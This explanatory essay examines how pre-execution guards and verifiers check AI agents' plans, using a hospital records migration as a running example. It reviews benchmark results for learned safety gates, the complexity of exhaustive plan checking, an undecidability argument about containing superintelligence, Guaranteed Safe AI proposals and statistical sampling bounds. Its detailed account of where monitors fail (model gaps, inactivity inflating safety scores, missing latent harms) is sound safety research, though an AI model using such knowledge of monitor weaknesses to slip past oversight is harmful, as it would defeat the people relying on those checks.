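Part of the decline should matter less for an oracle that checks whole plans, because the predictor in these tests also had to guess what the agent would do next. The hospital's oracle already has all four steps of the plan, so it only has to predict how the servers, the clinic and the patients will respond. Zhao and colleagues scored both kinds of error together, so their results don't show how much accuracy a complete plan would restore.

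### Feedback with the wrong content

If a gate makes agents safer because its forecasts are informative, spoiling the forecasts should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the office tasks by altering the feedback that the agent received. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or with filler of the same length, or damaged its key words. For example, the agent might read that the workspace contains several folders. More drastically, they reversed the whole assessment, so that a forecast of harm became a forecast of safety and vice versa. They also replaced the forecast with evidence from running the action in a sandbox.

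With irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern. Irrelevant text lowered both scores for Gemini-3.7-Flash, so at least one agent seems to have made some use of the explanations. The full reversal affected all three agents much more.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B: safety / completion | GLM-5.3-Flash: safety / completion | Gemini-3.7-Flash: safety / completion |
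|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast, no gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox evidence | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's explanation with irrelevant text but kept its original verdict, so the gate could still block actions that the predictor had flagged as risky. The result shows that an agent can become safer without a useful explanation, but not that the verdicts were worthless.

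The reversal did change the verdicts, but the agents still got their highest safety scores. If 5 of an agent's 100 proposed actions are risky and the predictor is always right, a reversed gate blocks the 95 harmless actions and allows the 5 risky ones. But the agent may never reach those five, because it can't, for example, publish a report that the gate stopped it from writing. The safety score subtracts points for violations, so an agent that does almost nothing keeps nearly all its points.

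Some of the safety measured with an ordinary gate may also come from the agent doing less. A gate can raise the safety score either by blocking the right actions or by blocking so many that the agent has fewer chances to break a rule. The office results show signs of both. GLM's gate raised its safety score by 10 points and lowered its completion score by 8, whereas Qwen's raised safety by 8 points and lowered completion by only about 1, which is hard to explain by inactivity alone. A gate that blocked the same share of actions at random would help separate the two effects, but Zhao and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

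The sandbox results suggest that better information can help some agents. Gemini's safety score was 10 points higher with sandbox evidence than with forecasts, and it completed slightly more tasks. The other two agents were about as safe with sandbox evidence as with forecasts. A verifier that accepts only observed facts would work similarly and have the same weakness, because evidence about one action reveals little about the actions that follow.

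### Counting only tasks completed safely

Counting only the tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule avoids rewarding inactivity. With SafePred, the share of such tasks still rose, from 22 to 34 per cent on OS-Harm and from 51.2 to 96.4 per cent on WASP. On a similar measure in the household test used by Zhao and colleagues, the gate clearly helped only one of four agents.

Vanguard's results are harder to interpret, because a guard can lower attack success by blocking harmless actions along with harmful ones. Xiong and colleagues report the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks for only one of their four benchmarks, AgentDojo, where the guard did not lower it. They give no such figure for LPS-Bench, where attack success fell the most, so some of that drop could come from blocking too much.

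In January 2026, Google added a Planning Critic to its commercial coding agent, Jules, to review the agent's plans. This kind of reviewer can reduce failures by flagging a missing test or an unclear plan, without predicting any outcome. A lower failure rate would therefore be weak evidence that the reviewer can predict harm.

### Harms on a list and runs of a few steps

Benchmark designers list in advance what counts as harm, and the guards often receive much the same list. For SafePred, Chen and colleagues took the safety policies from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. In the household tasks that Zhao and colleagues used, the predictor was particularly weak at detecting risk when it received only general safety advice or rules drawn from other tasks. Someone writing a list for a real workplace, such as the hospital, has no benchmark paper to take it from.

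The tests also cover short periods. SeerGuard forecasts one screen ahead, and the longest horizon in the study by Zhao and colleagues is six actions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations and rarely include delayed or gradual harm. Even their own long-term tasks end when the agent stops working. In the hospital example, the agent could finish the move, pass every check and shut down on Friday, and the first patient whose appointment was lost might arrive three weeks later.

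## Can every consequence of a real plan be checked?

The guards in those tests look a few actions ahead and compare what they find with a list of harms. The hospital might want more than that before it deletes its old records. An exhaustive check evaluates a plan in every case that the world model allows, not just in a sample. A plan that passes causes no harm anywhere in the model. For the hospital, such a check could try to cover:

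1. every branch of the plan, meaning every way that each step can turn out
2. every starting state, meaning every combination of facts that the hospital doesn't know
3. every effect that anyone might care about

A closed model contains a fixed list of facts and fixed rules for how each action changes them. If each fact is yes-or-no and the plan has a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many starting states and branches, so a computer could in principle check them all. But it can check only the effects included in the model. If the model leaves out the hospital's phone line, the computer won't find that patients could jam it while the booking site is down.

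### Counting the cases

Suppose the full plan for the move has 20 steps, one for each table in the hospital's database. Copying a table can succeed, stop partway or fail, so the plan can unfold in 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways. The hospital also has ten unanswered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the outside clinic still writes to the old server. These allow 1,024 starting states, so there are about 3.6 trillion cases in total.

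| Plan | Cases | Time at 1,000 cases a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, 10 unknown facts | 3.6 trillion | 113 years |
| 20 steps, 11 unknown facts | 7.1 trillion | 226 years |
| 21 steps, 10 unknown facts | 10.7 trillion | 339 years |
| 40 steps, 10 unknown facts | 12 billion trillion | 394 billion years |

A million computers working in parallel would finish checking the 20-step plan in about an hour, but the 40-step plan would still take them nearly 400,000 years.

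Steps that run at the same time add more cases. If two programs carry out ten steps each, the 20 steps can happen in 184,756 different orders.

A checker can often avoid most of this work by merging situations whose differences don't affect what follows. Suppose the later steps and the harm specification depend only on how many tables are complete, partial or missing, not on which ones. The 3.5 billion ways of copying the tables then lead to 231 different results. With 1,024 starting states, that makes 236,544 cases, which take about four minutes to check. The 40-step plan would take about 15 minutes.

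Merging situations is safe only if the differences between them don't affect any later step or any listed harm. If one table holds allergies and another holds parking permits, it matters which one is missing. When every combination of copied tables can lead to a different result, nothing can be merged and all 3.6 trillion cases remain. A checker that counts missing tables may be enough to check for lost appointments, but it would have to start again if the hospital added missing allergy warnings to its list of harms.

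The planner can make starting states easier to merge. If the plan first redirects the outside clinic and confirms that the redirection worked, it no longer matters whether the clinic was writing to the old server, so the number of starting states falls by half.

A mathematical proof can cover cases without testing them individually. In 2023, chip designers reported that a computer had proved a circuit for double-precision division correct in 7.5 hours. Such a circuit takes two 64-bit numbers, so there are about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, too many to try one by one. The designers divided the problem into parts that were easier to prove. For larger designs, engineers still rely on random tests as well as proofs.

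### How the work grows

A checker can find such shortcuts in some plans but not others, so computer scientists study how much work the hardest plans require. If the work grows polynomially, doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by a roughly fixed factor, such as 4 or 8. If it grows exponentially, each extra fact may double the work.

Checking a plan is easy if the starting state is known and each action has one known result. Nebel and Bäckström (1994) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* that a checker can then find the outcome in polynomial time by applying the actions in order. For the hospital, this means updating a list of facts 20 times. Even in this case, according to *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, checking becomes NP-complete if the plan must also follow from breaking a larger task down by set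 methods. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to confirm, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case.

Computing a plan's chance of success is harder, as Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. One of their examples is building a sandcastle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. A plan to dig twice and then build therefore succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 44 per cent.

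That is easy to work out because two yes-or-no facts, moat and castle, make only four states. Littman and colleagues prove that the work stays polynomial if someone has already listed every state. But thirty facts make over a billion states, and a planning problem usually comes as a short list of facts and rules. Measured against the length of that list, the problem is PP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PP. Problems in PP amount to deciding whether more than half of a possibly enormous number of combinations have some property.

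The proof uses a plan with a single step. Consider this formula:

(the clinic still writes OR the tool skips records) AND no backup exists

The step sets each of the three facts by a coin toss, and the plan succeeds if the formula is true. Three of the eight combinations make it true, so the chance of success is 37.5 per cent. Deciding whether the chance exceeds 50 per cent means deciding whether most combinations make the formula true, which is a standard PP-complete problem. With 60 facts, the plan would still have only one step but more than 10^18 combinations.

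A small change to this construction shows how hard it is to check every starting state. Suppose the three facts are unknown at the start, the step tosses no coins, and it causes harm whenever the formula is true. The plan is safe from every starting state only if no combination makes the formula true, and deciding that is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, the answer "no" always has a short proof. Here, someone can prove that the hospital's plan is unsafe from some starting state by naming that state and running the plan from it in the model. Some safe plans also have short proofs, but most computer scientists doubt that all of them do.

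*Validating Generalized Plans in the Presence of Incomplete Information* (Winslett, 1987) studies an early version of this question. An agent has a general plan, such as a way of getting to the airport, and wants to know whether it can follow the plan under a new constraint, such as not speeding. It could add the constraint as a condition on every action, or try to prove that the plan satisfies the constraint from every starting state that fits what it knows. Winslett found that the two methods are very similar in computational complexity, so the hospital should not expect to avoid the difficulty just by turning its harm specification into a rule for each step.

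Unknown timing causes a similar problem. In an example by Nebel and Bäckström, a robot has to enter one room to phone its master and another to charge its batteries. The steps of the two errands can happen in any of 20 orders. In some orders the phone call fails because the robot is in the wrong room, but the robot does not damage its batteries in any order. Deciding whether something holds in every order is coNP-complete, even for very simple events.

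| Question about a plan | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| What happens from a known start, if each action has one known result? | Polynomial |
| Is the plan safe from every possible starting state? | coNP-complete |
| Does a given fact hold whatever order the steps happen in? | coNP-complete |
| Is the chance of success above a limit? | PP-complete |
| Is it above a limit for a plan that can repeat steps? | PSPACE-complete, probably harder still |

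Worst-case results do not show that ordinary plans are hard to check. Nebel and Bäckström found that checking a plan can be easier than predicting everything that might follow from a set of events. If each action has a single fixed effect, a checker can decide in polynomial time whether every step can run in every permitted order and whether the plan reaches its goal. This works because each step's conditions must hold in every permitted order, so the checker can reject a plan as soon as one condition might fail. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, so heuristics that often work for NP problems might also work for evaluating plans.

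Finding a good plan is at least as hard as checking one in these models. Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sufficiently reliable plan exists is complete for a class that contains PP and is probably larger. *Computational complexity of planning and approximate planning in the presence of incompleteness* similarly finds that missing information moves planning from NP to the next level of difficulty. The oracle therefore has an advantage only over a planner that has to find a good plan. A planner can submit a bad or obscure plan with almost no computation, and the oracle still has to work out what that plan would do.

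### The proof that no program can recognise all harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether running it would harm humans. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021. Its argument builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general method can solve this problem.

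The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a checker that always decides correctly whether a program will cause harm.
2. Take any program T that has no contact with the outside world. Write a new program that runs T and, once T stops, does something that harms people.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore settle whether T stops. Since no method can do that for every T, the checker cannot exist.

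In the hospital example, the new program might run a script and then delete both copies of the records. A checker that can predict exactly what the deletion would do may still be unable to determine whether the script will ever finish, and so whether the deletion will happen. The proof therefore applies even to an oracle with a perfect model of the world.

But the result is about a single method that works for all programs, and the hospital only needs a verdict on one plan. A plan of 20 copying steps, each with a time limit, will certainly end, and the checker can work through it in a closed model. The gate could also refuse any plan containing a script without a time limit. With a limit of one hour, either the script finishes in time and the deletion follows, or the executor stops the script. If the script's input is known, the checker can run it for up to an hour to see which happens.

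The proof also requires the checker to answer "harmful" or "harmless" every time. A real gate can block any plan it can't decide about, so undecidability doesn't have to let harmful plans through, though it does cause the gate to block some harmless ones.

The halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. Waiting for that is often impractical, because even 100 bits of memory have about 10^30 possible states. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a tiny program with five working states and two symbols that takes 47,176,870 steps to stop. A short plan that starts a program can likewise have consequences that take a long time to work out.

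Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically how a program behaves, works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they argue that these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, since people would want it to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change, with the state of the whole world as its input.

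That reply is stronger against checking the planner than against checking its plans. The planner may be an arbitrarily complicated program, but the hospital can require it to submit a list of commands from a fixed menu, so that the gate checks only the list. This doesn't help if one of the commands starts another agent, or writes and runs a new program. The gate would then have to wait for the new program and check that too.

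Alfonseca and colleagues also admit that people already run billions of programs without proof of safety, and are confident that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their theorem cannot settle whether it would be, because it shows only that every checker fails on some cases, not how often a planner would produce such a case.

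### What the model leaves out

Suppose the hospital merges its cases, finishes the check in four minutes and finds no harm. That result is only about the model. The risk in the real hospital has an upper limit:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm in the model + chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters

If the check reduces the first term to zero and there is a 3 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, the limit is 3 per cent. Checking all 3.6 trillion cases one by one would not lower it, because every case comes from the same model. The 3 per cent has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how often earlier models of the hospital's systems turned out to be incomplete.

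An incomplete model can go wrong in two ways. First, an action may fail because it depends on a condition that nobody listed. For example, copying may work only if the nightly maintenance program doesn't restart the server. Planning researchers call this the qualification problem, because the list of conditions for a real action has no obvious end. Second, an action may have an unlisted side effect that undoes an earlier step. Switching the booking site to the new server might restore its old settings, including the clinic's old connection.

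People can make some parts of a model complete. A technician may be able to list everything the delete command does to the old server's disk, and the hospital can mark that description as complete. But nobody could honestly mark a description of how patients will respond to a frozen booking site as complete. Some will phone, some will walk in and some will give up. If enough phone at once, a patient with chest pain may not get through.

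The hospital can also change its systems to fit the model. If staff disconnect the old server from the network before copying starts, no clinic can write to it, not even one that nobody has thought of. The model can then leave out the clinics' connections, because they can't affect the records on that server. But the clinics' patients still need somewhere to book, so disconnecting the server may create a new unknown effect.

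The harm specification can also be incomplete. The hospital's list does not include an hour's wait on the phone, so a plan could pass every case in the model and still leave many people worse off.

A world model can also be accurate most of the time without being safe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey by Yu, describes six stages where errors can enter: the data, the model's memory, its predictions, its plans, the action itself and later updates. Yu notes that an error at one stage can spread to others and persist through updates. For example, an outdated list of accounts could leave a clinic out of the oracle's predictions. Checking every prediction would not reveal the omission, because every case would start from the same outdated list.

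### Guaranteed Safe AI

The researchers who come closest to claiming that such checks are feasible call their approach Guaranteed Safe AI. David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed an early version, the Open Agency Architecture, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. *Open Agency Architecture*, a page that collects writings on the proposal, also credits Eric Drexler.

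Dalrymple argues for proofs because a system can behave well in every state that people test and badly in a state they missed, and only an argument about all states can rule that out. He wants a program to use a model of how the world changes to calculate guaranteed upper limits on the probability of a catastrophe. He does not expect anyone to know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence will never lead to one.

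The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues turned this into a definition. The world model, safety specification and verifier must together produce a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof, a limit on probability or something comparable. There may be several world models, or a probability distribution over them, so the definition allows for the kind of uncertainty in the hospital's table of hypotheses.

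Under the definition, the world model should include all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification, and should overestimate them where feasible. It need not include every effect that anyone might care about. But the modellers have to decide whether an effect is relevant before they have traced its consequences. For example, a jammed phone line seems unrelated to lost appointments until someone remembers that older patients confirm theirs by phone.

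### Too many states or too little knowledge

One critic of Dalrymple's proposals doubted that this kind of checking is possible even in principle, because a model of the world would have too many states and actions. Existing tools can build a table of states by repeatedly querying a neural network for its action in each one. They must either stop when they reach their computing limit, leaving some states unchecked, or merge states, in which case the result depends on how well they merged them.

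Dalrymple accepted that computing time trades off against precision, but argued that a finite calculation can give a correct limit on risk even for a model with infinitely many states. If the limit is too high to justify using the AI's proposal, the proposal never leaves the box, so the method is useless in that case but not dangerous.

This answers the worry about size but not the one about missing effects. Suppose the hospital's plan has a true risk of 1 per cent. A rough calculation might prove only that the risk is below 20 per cent, so a gate with a limit of 5 per cent would falsely block the plan, and the records would stay where they are. Now suppose the true risk is 12 per cent because of a clinic that isn't in the model. The calculation might prove that the risk within the model is at most 1 per cent, and the gate would pass the plan.

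Dalrymple also didn't expect existing methods to scale. He thought that powerful AI would have to help search for proofs, and that the hardest part would be a framework for combining models of different kinds. In the hospital, a model of the server represents exact numbers of records, while a model of the patients represents health that changes gradually and behaviour that nobody can predict exactly. A proof about lost appointments would need both models. He suggested that researchers work on the problem of combining models first.

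A second group of critics points to gaps in what people know about the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive proofs. He argues that even with such rules, it would be very difficult for software to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson adds that engineers have understood such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker makes a similar objection about biology, saying that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology and that even the role of much human RNA is unknown.

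Some defenders agree with most of Dickson's specific points but disagree with the conclusion. They expect AI systems to become much better at mathematics, which could make proofs practical where people have found them too laborious. They also expect to face much more powerful adversaries, against whom ordinary testing may be too weak.

*Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes an early example of automated proof. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, then used an automatic method to extract its algorithm as a Python program. Using Dafny, a language for verifying programs, they proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example but argues that it makes quantitative safety limits realistic enough for the law to require them before anyone builds AI with general human-level ability,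 much as the law does for new drugs.

The addition example is good evidence that a proof can cover cases far beyond the training data. But the rules of addition are complete, and nothing outside them can change the answer. The example is therefore better evidence that a verifier could check the hospital's copying program than that it could check the whole move. Better automated mathematics would help a verifier search for proofs, but somebody would still have to look at the hospital's systems, or ask the people who use them, to discover an outside clinic.

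*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse. As an agent acts, it would refine a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic version for proofs. The paper cites existing ways to measure the error that this simplification introduces. The hospital could use them to estimate how much precision it loses by merging states. But measurements from ordinary days may contain little about a move that happens once every ten years.

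### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple's proposal became Safeguarded AI, a publicly funded research programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a note from March 2024, Dalrymple wrote that his programme thesis had made much of the 2022 draft outdated. He had stopped using the name "Open Agency Architecture" but still regarded Safeguarded AI as one.

The programme had £59 million in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's announcement *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Nine research teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. Oxford researchers led two of the projects.

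One of them deals with AI systems for business processes, which is the closest match to the hospital's move. Nobuko Yoshida, Dave Parker and their colleagues planned to describe these processes as probabilistic models, analyse them with PRISM, a set of verification tools, and work with companies to put the methods into practice. Business processes suit this approach relatively well, because much of the work follows written procedures that a model can represent.

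The other project is about the British electricity grid, where millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries may soon have to coordinate their use of power. The researchers planned to train many AI agents to make local decisions, and to develop safety specifications and test problems for them. According to the announcement, grid operators had not adopted this kind of training because it lacked safety guarantees.

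The announcement describes planned work, so it is evidence that funders and engineers take the approach seriously, but not that it succeeds. Both projects also concern limited systems with known equipment or procedures. A successful guarantee for either would be evidence that the hospital's servers and copying steps can be checked, but much weaker evidence that the reactions of patients and staff can be.

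## What can partial checking of a plan establish?

The hospital can't check all 3.6 trillion cases of its 20-step plan, but it can simulate a random sample of them. The sample size it needs depends on how rare a harm it wants to rule out, not on how many cases the plan has.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose each simulated run has a probability p of ending in harm, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all end without harm is then (1 − p)^n. If this is 5 per cent or less, a clean sample would be unlikely unless the true rate were below p, so the hospital can claim with 95 per cent confidence that harm is rarer than p. The number of runs follows from

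(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| Harm is rarer than | Clean runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 59 | 0.06 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 5 minutes |

Sampling takes five minutes rather than the 113 years needed to check every case, but it establishes less. If all 3.6 trillion cases are equally likely, a harm rate just below 1 in 100,000 still means nearly 36 million harmful cases. The claim also requires that no sampled run ends in harm. If one does, the hospital needs about 474,000 runs in total to make the same claim.

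*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) proves that the same formula holds for any measured outcome. If the worst of 59 simulated moves loses three appointments, the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of moves would lose more than three.

Drug safety experts know this as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators require it for side effects that never occurred in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. The same questions apply to simulated plans. A run shows no harm if the simulator doesn't log exposed records, or if it stops before the first patient with a lost appointment arrives.

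A small sample with no harmful answers gives little evidence about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much 520 harmless answers, the size of a common safety benchmark, should change someone's estimate of an AI model's harm rate. If the rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, this result divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14. If it is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers those odds by only 23 per cent.

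Testers can learn more from each run by testing the cases where failures are likely. Suppose a move can lose appointments only if the server restarts during copying, which happens in 1 move out of 1,000. The hospital can simulate only moves with a restart. After 299 clean runs, it can say that fewer than 1 restart in 100 causes a loss, so fewer than 1 move in 100,000 loses appointments. Random sampling would have taken about 300,000 runs to show this.

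Importance sampling generalizes this idea. It simulates dangerous circumstances more often than they occur and gives those runs less weight in the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that the reliability of such an estimate is hard to judge when there are few simulations. The restart calculation also depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure and on restarts being the only danger.

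### Mistakes that every run shares

The 300,000 runs are evidence about the simulator, which may not match the hospital. Suppose its builders assumed that the outside clinic had stopped using the old server. Every run ends well, and the hospital concludes that harm is rarer than 1 in 100,000. But based on the log, there is still a 2.4 per cent chance that the clinic writes to that server, which is about 2,400 times the claimed limit.

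Another million runs would not correct for a mistake in the simulator. Lucky and unlucky runs tend to cancel out in a large sample, but the mistake affects every run in the same way.

If the builders know they are unsure about the clinic, they can include that doubt in the simulator. The simulator would then have the clinic write to the old server in 2.4 per cent of runs, and about 7,300 of the 300,000 runs would end in a loss. The builders can only do this for doubts that somebody has thought of.

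Robotics researchers call the difference between a simulator and the world the sim-to-real gap. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes two ways to allow for it. Engineers can assume a limit on the gap or measure it with paired trials, such as having a robot move the same red box from the same position in the simulator and in reality. The hospital could similarly copy the same thousand records in its simulator and in the real system. This would test the hospital's model of the copying tool but not its model of the patients.

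*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) presents a method whose safety guarantee does not depend on the quality of the simulator. The method needs more data from real use when the simulator is poor, so it suits a robot whose software changes every week better than a hospital that moves its records once.

### Calculating with a learned model of the agent

A guard can learn a small model of an agent's behaviour and calculate risks from it, instead of simulating whole runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a guard, originally called Pro2Guard. It calculates a probability from recorded runs, whereas SafePred gets a risk score from a language model.

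In the paper's example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses the yes-or-no facts that matter for this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state, and one of them is unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. For example, 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", or about 17 per cent. It also adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that rare events missing from the records aren't given a probability of zero.

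The query is the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state from its present one. Suppose a hospital's agent has copied some records but not compared them with the originals. In past moves, it compared them next 90 per cent of the time, copied them again 4 per cent of the time, and deleted the originals 6 per cent of the time. Copying again leads back to the same state, so the probability u of an unchecked deletion satisfies

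u = 0.06 + 0.04 × u,

which gives 6.25 per cent. If comparing the records removes the danger, the probability of staying safe is 93.75 per cent, and a guard that requires 95 per cent would intervene. ProbGuard solves such problems with PRISM, the set of tools that the Oxford researchers planned to use for business processes.

Wang and colleagues tested the guard on household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. When the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the guard either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

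| Guard | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs but cut completed tasks by more than four-fifths. A warning kept most of the completed tasks and still prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs. The hospital's gate gets the same advantage by sending a plan back instead of refusing it.

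Wang and colleagues also tested the guard in a driving simulator. In one scenario, the guard warned of a collision an average of 38.66 seconds ahead, but only at a threshold that also raised an alarm in every safe run. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, the average warning across seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to prevent a collision, to 15.84 seconds.

ProbGuard can in principle guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that its estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true probability. For the household tasks, this requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues used 30 per task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results in the table. Even with the guarantee, an error of up to 10 percentage points would be too large for a gate with a limit of 5 per cent.

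The guarantee also assumes that the expert chose the right facts. If no fact records whether the clinic still uses the old server, the model treats a move made while the clinic uses it and a move made after the clinic has left as the same state, and gives both the same risk. More recorded runs would make that risk estimate more precise but would not separate the two cases.

### Approving a plan only on observed facts

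A predictor can also have a smaller role, in which its forecasts may rule out plans but never approve one. Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, builds a planning system on this principle. A language model proposes several plans and lists the facts that each one depends on. The system keeps observed facts and predicted facts in separate stores, and deals with each unknown fact as follows:

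1. The predictor estimates whether the fact is true, using only observed facts. An earlier guess can therefore never support a later one.
2. If the estimate is close to 50 per cent or very uncertain, the agent checks the fact in the environment and stores the result as observed.
3. Otherwise, the system stores the prediction as a belief.
4. The system discards every plan that depends on the opposite answer.

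A verifier then checks the best remaining plan, using only the observed facts and what follows from them. The plan runs only if these are enough to show that it will work.

Suppose the predictor gives a 97.6 per cent chance that the outside clinic has stopped using the old server. The system may discard a plan that depends on the clinic still using it. But it can't approve the hospital's four steps, which depend on the clinic having stopped, until someone phones the clinic to check. If the clinic is still using the server, the agent has to plan again, which takes some time, but no appointments are lost.

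Qu proves a limit on the remaining risk:

probability that an approved plan works ≥ 1 − sum of the error rates of the facts checked.

If the agent checks three facts and each check is wrong 1 per cent of the time, an approved plan has at least a 97 per cent chance of working. This bound doesn't depend on the predictor's error rate. The proof assumes that the facts known at the start are correct and that the verifier never approves a plan that would fail even if all its facts were right.

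A plan "works" here if the agent can carry out the steps and reach the goal, even if someone is harmed. To use the method for safety, the hospital would have to state in the goal which harms to avoid, for example by requiring that no booking exists only on the old server. Checking a fact can also have side effects. In the household tests, the agent may have to open a container to see what is inside, and a trial copy on a live server could slow down the hospital's work.

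Qu tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks. The system completed 98.7 per cent of them, compared with 98.3 per cent for the best earlier system, a difference of less than one task. Removing the verifier gives better evidence for the principle, because it raised the failure rate from 2 to 9 per cent. But the system also learned from its failures over several rounds, and it completed only 88 per cent of tasks before the first round of learning.

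On ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, the system scored 61.36 on familiar tasks and 58.62 on unfamiliar ones. The best earlier system scored 60.12 and 54.75. The paper still describes this test as planned, with details to follow, so the result deserves less weight.

The method is only as reliable as the observations it uses. If the program that compares the two servers always skips the same table, the agent will store "the copy is complete" as an observed fact, and the verifier will rely on it.

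### A kitchen with complete rules

A checker can be more thorough in a closed domain, where people have listed every object, every action and every effect that counts. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, which allow about 46,800 interactions. The actions and objects come from online recipes. A language model drafted the rules for them, and people corrected the drafts.

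A program applies a plan's actions one at a time and tracks the state of the whole kitchen. It reports an immediate failure when an action is impossible, such as picking up an egg while holding a bowl. After the last action, it checks for latent failures, which don't stop the plan but spoil the result. For example, slicing raw chicken contaminates the cutting board, which contaminates any salad vegetables that touch it. Every action still runs normally, but the salad is unsafe and no later action can fix it.

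Six language models each wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 17 error-free plans. GPT-5.4 wrote 13, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 11, and the three open-weight models wrote at most one each. Depending on the model, between 29 and 56 per cent of the plans contained latent failures.

Lu and colleagues then told the models to simulate ahead. Before each action, the model had to predict how the kitchen would change, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. GPT-5.4's error-free plans rose from 13 to 54, and Claude's from 11 to 52. But both models had more reasoning time in these runs, which may explain part of the gain. DeepSeek V3.2 is a fairer comparison because its settings stayed the same, and its error-free plans rose from 1 to 26. The two weakest models wrote no more error-free plans than before.

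When GPT-5.4 only had to keep track of the kitchen's state, it had fewer immediate failures but as many latent ones as before. When it only had to check for hazards, its latent failures fell by half. This supports the earlier distinction between forecasting an outcome and judging whether it is harmful.

Checking each step as it ran did not solve the problem either. When GPT-5.4 received an update from the kitchen program after every action, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Contaminating the bread produces no error message, and replanning added more actions that could contaminate it. A hospital server would likewise report a successful deletion even if someone still needed the records.

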